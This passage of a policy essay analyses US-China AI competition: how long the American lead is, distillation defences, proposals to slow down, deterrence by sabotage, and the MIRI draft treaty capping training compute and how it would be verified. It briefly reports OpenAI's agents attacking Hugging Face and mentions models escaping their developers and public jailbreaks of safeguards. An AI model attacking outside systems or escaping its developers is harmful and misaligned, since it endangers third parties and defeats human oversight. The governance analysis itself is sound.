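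| American pace | Chinese companies keep the full benefit of copying | They can overtake only by their own research |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 28 months | 52 months |
| Half | 14 months | 26 months |
| Full pause | 7 months | 13 months |

The truth probably lies between the columns. A company that has copied a strong model can use the copy to do better research, so some of the benefit must last. But there are signs that Chinese developers need a steady supply of new American models. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Anthropic's models in one campaign, which mostly targeted software engineering and long tasks. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is now struggling with American defences against distillation.

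Those defences are new, and it is unclear how well they will work. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese companies can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes, and they can test the code themselves. ChinaTalk's author suspects that they have copied most in coding. Copying may also matter most for safety there, since a model that programs well can help to build its successor or break into other people's computers.

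Some people doubt that China depends so much on the United States, because its companies have been very good at getting more from fewer chips. ChinaTalk replies that American companies can run more experiments and also quickly adopt Chinese discoveries. That is plausible, and it suggests another reason not to panic about being overtaken. If China moved ahead, American companies could copy its models in turn, at least while Chinese developers kept publishing the weights.

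American companies could also keep developing at full speed but release each model six months later. Chinese companies would then have older models to learn from, so the true American lead would probably stay the same or grow. Elon Musk favours something similar. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Longer testing before release might prevent misuse, but it would do much less to stop a dangerous model from escaping the company that built it.

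### Spending the lead on safety

People disagree about what the United States should do with its lead in AI. ChinaTalk's essay argues for slowing down first. It claims that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than most people think, so it could regulate its AI companies without waiting for an agreement with China. In December the United States was perhaps seven to nine months ahead. The essay argues that the purpose of a lead is to give a country time for precautions it could not take in a close race.

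The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likewise thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argued in November 2025 that safety rules would affect the race so little that it was hard to say whether they would help or hurt. It estimated that the United States had a tenfold advantage in computing power, worth a lead of one to two years. The Institute for Progress's estimate is lower, but even by that estimate, a rule that delayed each model by a few weeks would leave most of the lead intact.

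The best argument against slowing down first is that nobody knows the size of the lead well enough to give up part of it safely. A government that planned on a seven-month lead might have only four months, and by the time tests showed that China had caught up, it would be too late to recover the difference. The government also needs to keep some of its lead in reserve for surprises, such as a Chinese discovery that reduces the number of chips needed to develop AI.

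This is a good argument only against giving up the whole lead. A government could give up three months of its lead, measure the gap again and decide whether to continue slowing down. This slowdown would also be easier to reverse than most of the steps Osgood recommended. The United States would gain even if China did not respond, because its own AI systems would be safer. By contrast, a country that gives up warheads unilaterally does so mainly in the hope that its rival will do the same.

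### Denying chips, then slowing

Amodei also wants the United States to slow down before China agrees to, but by less than its lead. His September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
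2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in training models "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He proposes American legislation that would include speed limits on AI's role in improving itself.

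The size of the lead limits how much he would slow down. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". His methods include refusing to sell China advanced chips, stopping smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

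There is evidence that restricting China's access to chips could slow its AI development. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will supply about two thirds of China's computing power by the end of 2027. When Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that China "meaningfully lags only on compute", not on energy or talent. Qian agrees that chips are the main constraint, because China's plentiful electricity is little use for AI without them. The Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its models because it has fewer chips to rent.

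Anthropic has described a future in which democracies tighten these controls and have a commanding lead by 2028. The Decoder reports that the company expects the lead to be 12 to 24 months in that case. By the arithmetic above, a country needs a lead of that size to slow down alone for an extra year or two.

Qian objects that almost nobody says how large a lead would be enough. When she asked people in Washington, they had no clear answer, and the policies she looked at seemed to follow the rule that a larger lead is always better. Americans tend to take any Chinese strength, such as electricity or the number of engineers, as a sign that China is about to catch up. If so, "get ahead first" could be a permanent reason not to slow down. Amodei could answer this objection by saying how large the lead must be before the slowdown starts and how much of it he would give up.

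The plan could also provoke China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but raises the question of how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China can restrict rare earths, and Kyle Chan told NDTV that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. Chip controls also make the third step harder, as the 2024 talks suggested, although Washington could offer to relax them in return for Chinese restraint.

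Amodei's company would also benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not make the argument wrong.

### Both slow down or neither does

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. A halt in one country would then protect no one, so they want a worldwide ban. People who are less pessimistic can reach a similar conclusion from the trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it were sure that the other would too. Finke assumes an agreement among NATO's members and China that limits the computing power used to train a model, and considers how that agreement could end.

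The strongest argument for slowing down together is that it no longer matters how long a lead would last. If both countries go at half pace, the leader stays ahead and both gain time, and neither has to guess how much of China's progress is copied. The time they can gain is also no longer limited to seven months.

Insisting that both countries slow down or neither does lets each government block the other's precautions. China has reasons to refuse, and a joint agreement would require checking what happens in thousands of data centres. If the United States would be safer with some precautions even while China raced, it makes no sense to delay them until China signs. Waiting for China makes more sense for a complete halt, which would use up the whole US lead in about seven months, than for a modest slowdown.

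thezvi complains that Amodei leaves part of this question open. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he has not said clearly whether he would want one that included every relevant country. An answer would show whether China is his main objection or only one of several.

### Nobody slows down

President Trump opposes any slowdown and told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, formerly his chief adviser on AI, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". If the first country to build much more powerful AI gains a lasting military advantage, even a small risk of losing the race may be worse than the risks of running it. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, in which case each month of delay would also lead to deaths that could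 have been prevented.

Beijing also rejects the slowdown Amodei proposed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to exclude China from "the global AI governance system". China's government has proposed international rules of its own and does not claim that AI is safe. It objects to a slowdown on American terms, so it might accept a different one.

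The best reply to Trump is that racing does not keep a dangerous technology from China for long. 80,000 Hours points out that people should expect whatever worries them about today's best American model to appear in a Chinese model about six months later. If Chinese companies rely on copying, faster American progress also speeds up Chinese progress. The United States may stay seven months ahead, but both countries then reach dangerous levels of capability sooner and have less time to prepare.

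American policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 the government allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, one of its better chips, to China, and Sacks had pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's sales abroad. If every month counted, those chips should have stayed in the United States, where companies were short of them. The November rule on remote access fits the argument better.

### Keeping the capability and deterring rivals

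In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They do not ask the leading country to slow down first. They expect that if any state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, the others would sabotage its project, first by spying and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by bombing its data centres. Each state would know this and hold back from the attempt. The three writers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

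Leading states would meanwhile keep AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They would track advanced chips, guard their models' weights and build safeguards into the models. They would still compete, for example by making more chips at home. The plan resembles the nuclear order, in which a few nuclear-armed states deter one another and cooperate to stop the weapons from spreading.

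This approach is attractive mainly because it requires little trust. The United States and China both want to keep dangerous AI tools from terrorists, and each can threaten the other's data centres without a treaty. A follower that fears being left permanently behind could try to prevent that by threatening the leader's data centres instead of racing.

But deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise, and outsiders would struggle to tell when a company had moved from building an ordinary model to attempting dominance. A state might attack too early out of fear or notice the attempt too late. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept some of this danger and suggest that states agree on rules for escalation and place data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce the damage from a mistaken attack without making one less likely.

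To keep AI from rogue actors, the leading states would also have to stop companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best models with public weights trailed the best closed models by only four months on average. A ban would affect Chinese companies, which have built much of their popularity on publishing their models' weights. States without a frontier developer could also repeat India's complaint about the NPT.

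### What happened when companies held back

AI companies slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, which gives limited evidence about whether rivals follow. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. Both companies were dealing with their own security failures, so these pauses do not show that one followed the other. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, and within days Google announced a new flagship model.

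Anthropic's earlier promise is more discouraging. Its safety policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors did not pause. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company founded on caution had apparently decided that it could stop alone only when it was well ahead. But Anthropic never stopped under the earlier policy, so we don't know how its rivals would have responded.

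Rivals have followed a first move on a smaller matter. After Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators in September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would too. The White House later encouraged similar steps across the industry. According to thezvi, both companies have withheld some of the access that the promise implied, to protect their trade secrets. Leaders and followers both seem willing to match a step that doesn't change their position in the race, but less willing when it exposes valuable information. Inspecting Soviet uranium in 1946 raised the same difficulty.

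In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) warns against leaving decisions about slowing down to companies. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. A leading company can gain from rules that keep competitors in their current order, and so can a leading state, which is why China is suspicious of such proposals.

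In other ways, companies are a poor guide to how states would behave. Amodei says Anthropic can influence other companies because they compete for the same employees. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those firms then take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. China's government is under no comparable pressure to match American restraint, and it risks more than lost sales if it falls behind. Also, if Anthropic slows down first and OpenAI refuses to follow, Congress can pass a law that binds both, but no government can impose a law on both the United States and China.

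## What would a phased AI agreement ask of each state, and when?

No government can make law for both the United States and China, so limits on both would have to come from an agreement that each expects to gain from. Since 2024, the two governments have reached three small understandings on how armed forces use AI and how the governments talk to each other about it. Neither country has agreed to limit the models it builds.

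### What the United States and China have agreed so far

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no provision for inspection.

The second understanding came from President Trump's summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026. It set up regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except in what they call the talks. The White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the administration's term for AI in general, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which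 incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, and that the two governments still have to decide which military actions are "major". In the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's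 *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American companies had to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has been less consistent. He has said he opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI, but Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be nearly the most the two countries can agree to for now, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

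The talks could still prepare for a larger agreement. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. If the two countries ever agreed to limits, they could also use an incident channel to raise complaints about breaches.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

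Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full treaty for such a limit, with fifteen articles and a commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that no government is ready to sign it.

The draft agreement's first article forbids every party to develop superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, so the draft limits the amount of computation, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations).

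| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start well below the frontier. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times as much computation as the upper limit allows, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit. People could keep using those models, but developers could not improve them much.

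To enforce the limits, each state would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, move it to a declared site and register it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run on them would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. They would also have to check that chips at these sites were running existing models and not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange far more data, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. Inspectors could also measure power use and repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results matched.

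### Who would control the treaty?

The draft sets the same training limits for every party but does not give the parties equal control over them. An Executive Council would set policy, appoint the head of the technical staff and approve inspections of suspected sites. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. It could amend the treaty by itself, while the other parties could only make recommendations. Even the NPT gives all its parties a vote on amendments. Under the draft, India or Brazil would therefore give up frontier training without a vote on when they could resume it.

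Scher and colleagues want a small council because AI changes fast and no treaty would work without these two countries. They expect that other powerful states may negotiate a seat. The pace of change is a good reason to let two governments adjust a technical threshold, but a much weaker reason to let them rewrite the treaty.

Under the draft's consensus rule, the two leading members, China and the United States, could each veto an inspection of a suspicious building on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Baruch insisted in 1946 that no great power should be able to use a veto to shield a violator. The draft partly makes up for the veto with permanent inspectors at declared sites and each country's own intelligence services. As a last resort, it also lets any party take "protective actions", from cyberattacks to bombing data centres, against a state that is trying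 to build superintelligence. These actions don't need the council's permission, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. An accused great power could therefore veto the mild responses but not the most dangerous one. It would be safer to let the council order an inspection without the vote of the state under suspicion.

The draft addresses part of China's complaint about American chip controls. Sales of AI chips between parties would normally go ahead, which would end the main restriction, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent, so Washington could still refuse those. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty gives up the American lead, in the sense that American companies could no longer extend it. Those companies would still have the better existing models, and China would remain behind in making chips.

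States that stay out would fare much worse. Parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and would need approval to sell them other advanced chips. Non-parties would also face protective actions if they tried to build superintelligence. A party leaving the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. The NPT requires no such surrender, so North Korea could leave with its reactor. The stricter rule would help only if the departing state cooperated, and a government leaving to race probably would not.

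### When should the limits end?

The draft treaty has no end date. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but only the council could change the limits. Scher and colleagues think a halt might last for decades. They suggest lifting it after researchers have a record of solving alignment problems (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and have agreed on which methods work. The treaty text does not bind the council to either condition.

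A limit with no provision for ending it would repeat what states without nuclear weapons dislike most about the NPT, an inequality that nobody has to end. If the United States or China refused to relax the limits, other countries could not easily tell whether it was acting out of real concern for safety or to hold back a competitor.

Finke looked at how eight earlier arrangements end, including the NPT and the treaties on strategic missiles. None of them names a goal that would end the treaty once its parties had reached it. He therefore considers what might justify raising a limit on computing power step by step, and each candidate has a drawback:

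- A fixed date is easy to check but ignores the danger. Companies that expect the limit to expire can also spend the last year preparing to race.
- A period without AI accidents is weak evidence, since larger models may fail in new ways. Somebody who wants to keep the limits could also cause an accident.
- A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments may not want to be bound by its opinion.
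- A technical test can give false comfort. In one that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none got harmful answers on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could leave in time if an outsider started building one.

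Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire, whereas under the draft treaty, a government that wants to keep the limits can reject every relaxation. A compromise would raise the limit by a fixed amount each year that the parties failed to agree, so that refusing to agree would lead to neither a permanent freeze nor an immediate race.

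### Technology in return for restraint

A follower that dislikes a limit may accept it if the leading state offers something in return, as Stafford and Trager proposed. In the earlier example, Chinese leaders who were optimistic about the race valued racing at 0.6 and an agreement at 0.5. They would accept the agreement if the leading state gave them something worth a little more than 0.1 to them.

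The leader may be able to make such a transfer and still gain from the agreement. Suppose, using invented values, that the same agreement is worth 1.5 to the United States, and racing with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth 1.08. The United States could then give up anything less than 0.42 and still do better than by racing. If what one country gives up is worth the same to the other, any transfer between 0.1 and 0.42 would leave both better off by their own estimates.

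The hard part is finding something the follower wants but cannot use to race. Medicines discovered with AI would fit fairly well, but training methods would not. Chips are in between, because the same chip can run a hospital's chatbot or train a dangerous model. The NPT had the same difficulty with uranium enrichment.

Sharing is also risky for whichever side goes first. A leader that shares knowledge early cannot take it back, so it has no means of holding the follower to its promise. A follower that stops early may never receive what the leader offered. Renting out computing time reduces the leader's risk, because the supplier can cut off service within minutes if the follower cheats. But after foreign users lost access to two American models overnight in June 2026, other governments will want hardware on their own soil. A reasonable compromise would be to deliver chips in small batches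 and keep them under inspection in the recipient's country.

Scher and colleagues make supervised access to chips the main reward for joining their treaty. They also mention pooled computing, which would let countries benefit from AI without building their own programmes. Their draft includes no fund like the one that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol, so the poorest countries might gain little from permission to buy chips.

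### A schedule in five steps

The following schedule is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and its dates and limits are invented. States would first take the steps that require little sacrifice, and would take the more dangerous ones only after inspections have started to work.

| Step | Who moves | Main risk | What others can check | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–4: declare data centres with more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent | The United States, then China a month later | A rival learns which sites to sabotage | Satellite images, power lines and chip sales | The cap does not start until the state explains the missing site |
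| Months 5–7: cap each training run at 10²⁷ FLOP | Both on the same day | The other side trains a larger model in secret | Activity at declared sites, but not what the chips compute | The other side may drop the cap at once |
| Months 8–24: inspect sites and release chips | Both open sites in pairs, and the United States licenses a batch of chips after each round | Trade secrets leak, and China keeps the chips if the deal fails | The size of each training run at declared sites | Chip deliveries stop, and the cap lapses after 30 days if the breach continues |
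| Months 12–24: share access with other states | The United States and China supply computing time, then the others register their large clusters | Users train banned models, or suppliers break their promise | Suppliers see how much each user computes, and users see what arrives | Suppliers cut off a cheating user, and users may stop registering if supplies fail |
| Year 3 review, year 5 exit | All parties | One state blocks every proposal | Inspection records and published safety tests | If they cannot agree, the cap triples each year until they do |

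The United States declares first because it has less to lose. Companies and journalists have already reported the locations of many large American data centres. A Chinese list might reveal more, and China could not take it back. The Soviet Union had the same worry about the uranium survey in 1946. The threshold is far higher than the draft treaty's 16 chips because intelligence services can probably find a 10,000-chip site on their own. Each government can therefore test the other's honesty before it risks anything larger. If a site is missing from a list, the accused state could follow the draft's timetable, which gives it 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain.

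The cap in months 5 to 7 is the same for both countries but would affect the United States first, assuming its largest training runs are closer to the limit. The United States would give up at most about three months of a seven-month lead, and less if its companies kept improving their methods. The leader in the earlier example needed to be 60 per cent sure that the follower would match the shorter pause.

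During those three months nobody can see from outside what the chips are computing, so the cap rests partly on trust. It is deliberately high for that reason. A training run takes roughly

time in seconds = FLOP / (number of H100s × 10¹⁵),

if the chips work at about half their top speed. A site with 100,000 chips would need almost four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so a state that cheated there from the first day would still be training when inspectors arrived. A site five times as large could finish in little over three weeks. The first inspectors would therefore also need to see the site's power and network records for the months before they came.

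In the third step, China and the United States both open their sites to inspectors, and China receives chips. By the earlier estimate of what computing power is worth, a batch of chips that increased China's total computing power by a tenth would cut the American lead by about two weeks. If China then expelled the inspectors, the United States would have lost those two weeks, but it could refuse to send the next batch.

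The draft treaty requires developers to show the technical staff all their code and data before a monitored run, which frontier companies would resist for fear of losing trade secrets. Early inspections could require less disclosure. Inspectors might be able to establish the size of a run from measurements of power and data traffic and a few repeated computations, without learning how the company designed the model.

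In the fourth step, the suppliers move before the countries that lack a frontier developer. Those countries have no frontier training to stop, but their registers matter because they could host someone else's secret data centre. If the promised computing time did not arrive, they could suspend their own duty, much as developing countries could seek relief under the Montreal Protocol. They should also have a vote at the year-three review, when the parties would decide the conditions for raising the cap. Without that vote, they would have little more influence than the draft treaty gives them.

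### Could a state hide a project?

A state could sign the agreement and train a forbidden model at an undeclared site. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate how easily others could find sites of different sizes. The last two columns apply the formula above.

| Hidden H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very good | 3 hours | 4 months |
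| 10,000 | Probably good | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Perhaps poor | 4 months | Over 300 years |

Under the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors would have to find quite small sites, because a thousand hidden chips could exceed the limit in under two weeks. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because only a very large site could exceed it quickly enough to be useful. But the higher cap would also allow much more capable models, and nobody knows whether those would be safe.

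Sales records would not reveal every hidden site. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. A state might also spread training over many small sites, so their draft agreement bans research into doing that efficiently. Monitoring researchers may help as much as monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, and think only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. If many of those few hundred disappeared into government jobs, other countries would notice. The draft also offers asylum to anyone who reports a secret project.

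These methods would probably expose a large programme, but this might take some months. They are less reliable against a government that starts hiding chips before it signs, and under the schedule, a government would have four months' warning before the cap began.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

A cap on computing power also weakens over time, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after five years a training run would match one that uses 243 times as much computation today.

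That would undermine both parts of the schedule. Companies that obeyed the cap could still build much stronger models every year, and a hidden site would become more useful. A thousand chips would need 32 years to match a 10²⁷ FLOP run today, but after five years they could do it in about seven weeks.

The parties could lower the cap each year to a third of its previous level. Starting from 10²⁷ FLOP, it would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ after a little over six years. This would hold the capabilities of legal models roughly steady if algorithmic progress were smooth, but it often comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved as much computation at once as about two years of typical progress. Lowering the cap would also do nothing about hidden sites, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller ones.

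The draft treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with funding, teaching or publishing that research. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these bans but see no other way to stop progress. They are probably right that a cap alone cannot hold AI capability constant for decades. But a research ban is hard to verify, because governments cannot look for ideas by satellite as they can for data centres. Three people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm, and a ban on publishing would make their work harder for other countries to notice.

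The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to do much AI research. Its commentary warns that if they could, inspectors would also have to control what models do after training. If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, an agreement that let companies run their present models freely would leave them with a growing supply of artificial researchers. Checking what those models were working on would be far more intrusive than measuring the size of a training run.

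For a first agreement of five years, a falling cap and frequent reviews seem more realistic than a research ban. They would slow progress and give governments time to learn how inspection works, but they could not guarantee that nobody would build superintelligence.

### A third state outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next country might reach today's frontier in a couple of years. Members would then have to bring that country into the agreement, prevent it from catching up, or abandon their own limits.

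Denying chips to a state outside the agreement is the most promising way to restrain it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan could take part without signing, just as it already accepts nuclear inspections without being a party to the NPT. China is developing its own chip industry, so it would have to refuse sales too. An agreement that included China would make it much harder for an outsider to get chips than American export controls can alone.

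Chips that the outsider already had would still be a problem. Members could watch for new data centres and raise their cap if one approached it. This would be less drastic than Finke's withdrawal clause and would keep the inspections in place, but an outsider could then undo the cap for everyone by building data centres.

Under the draft, members would attack the outsider's data centres if sanctions failed. Its commentary cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear plants in 2025 as a precedent. Those strikes also helped to divide the NPT's members at their 2026 conference. The threat would be least credible against Russia or another nuclear-armed state, because bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war. Members would have to rely on denying such a state chips and offering it access, and would probably have to give it a seat on the council.
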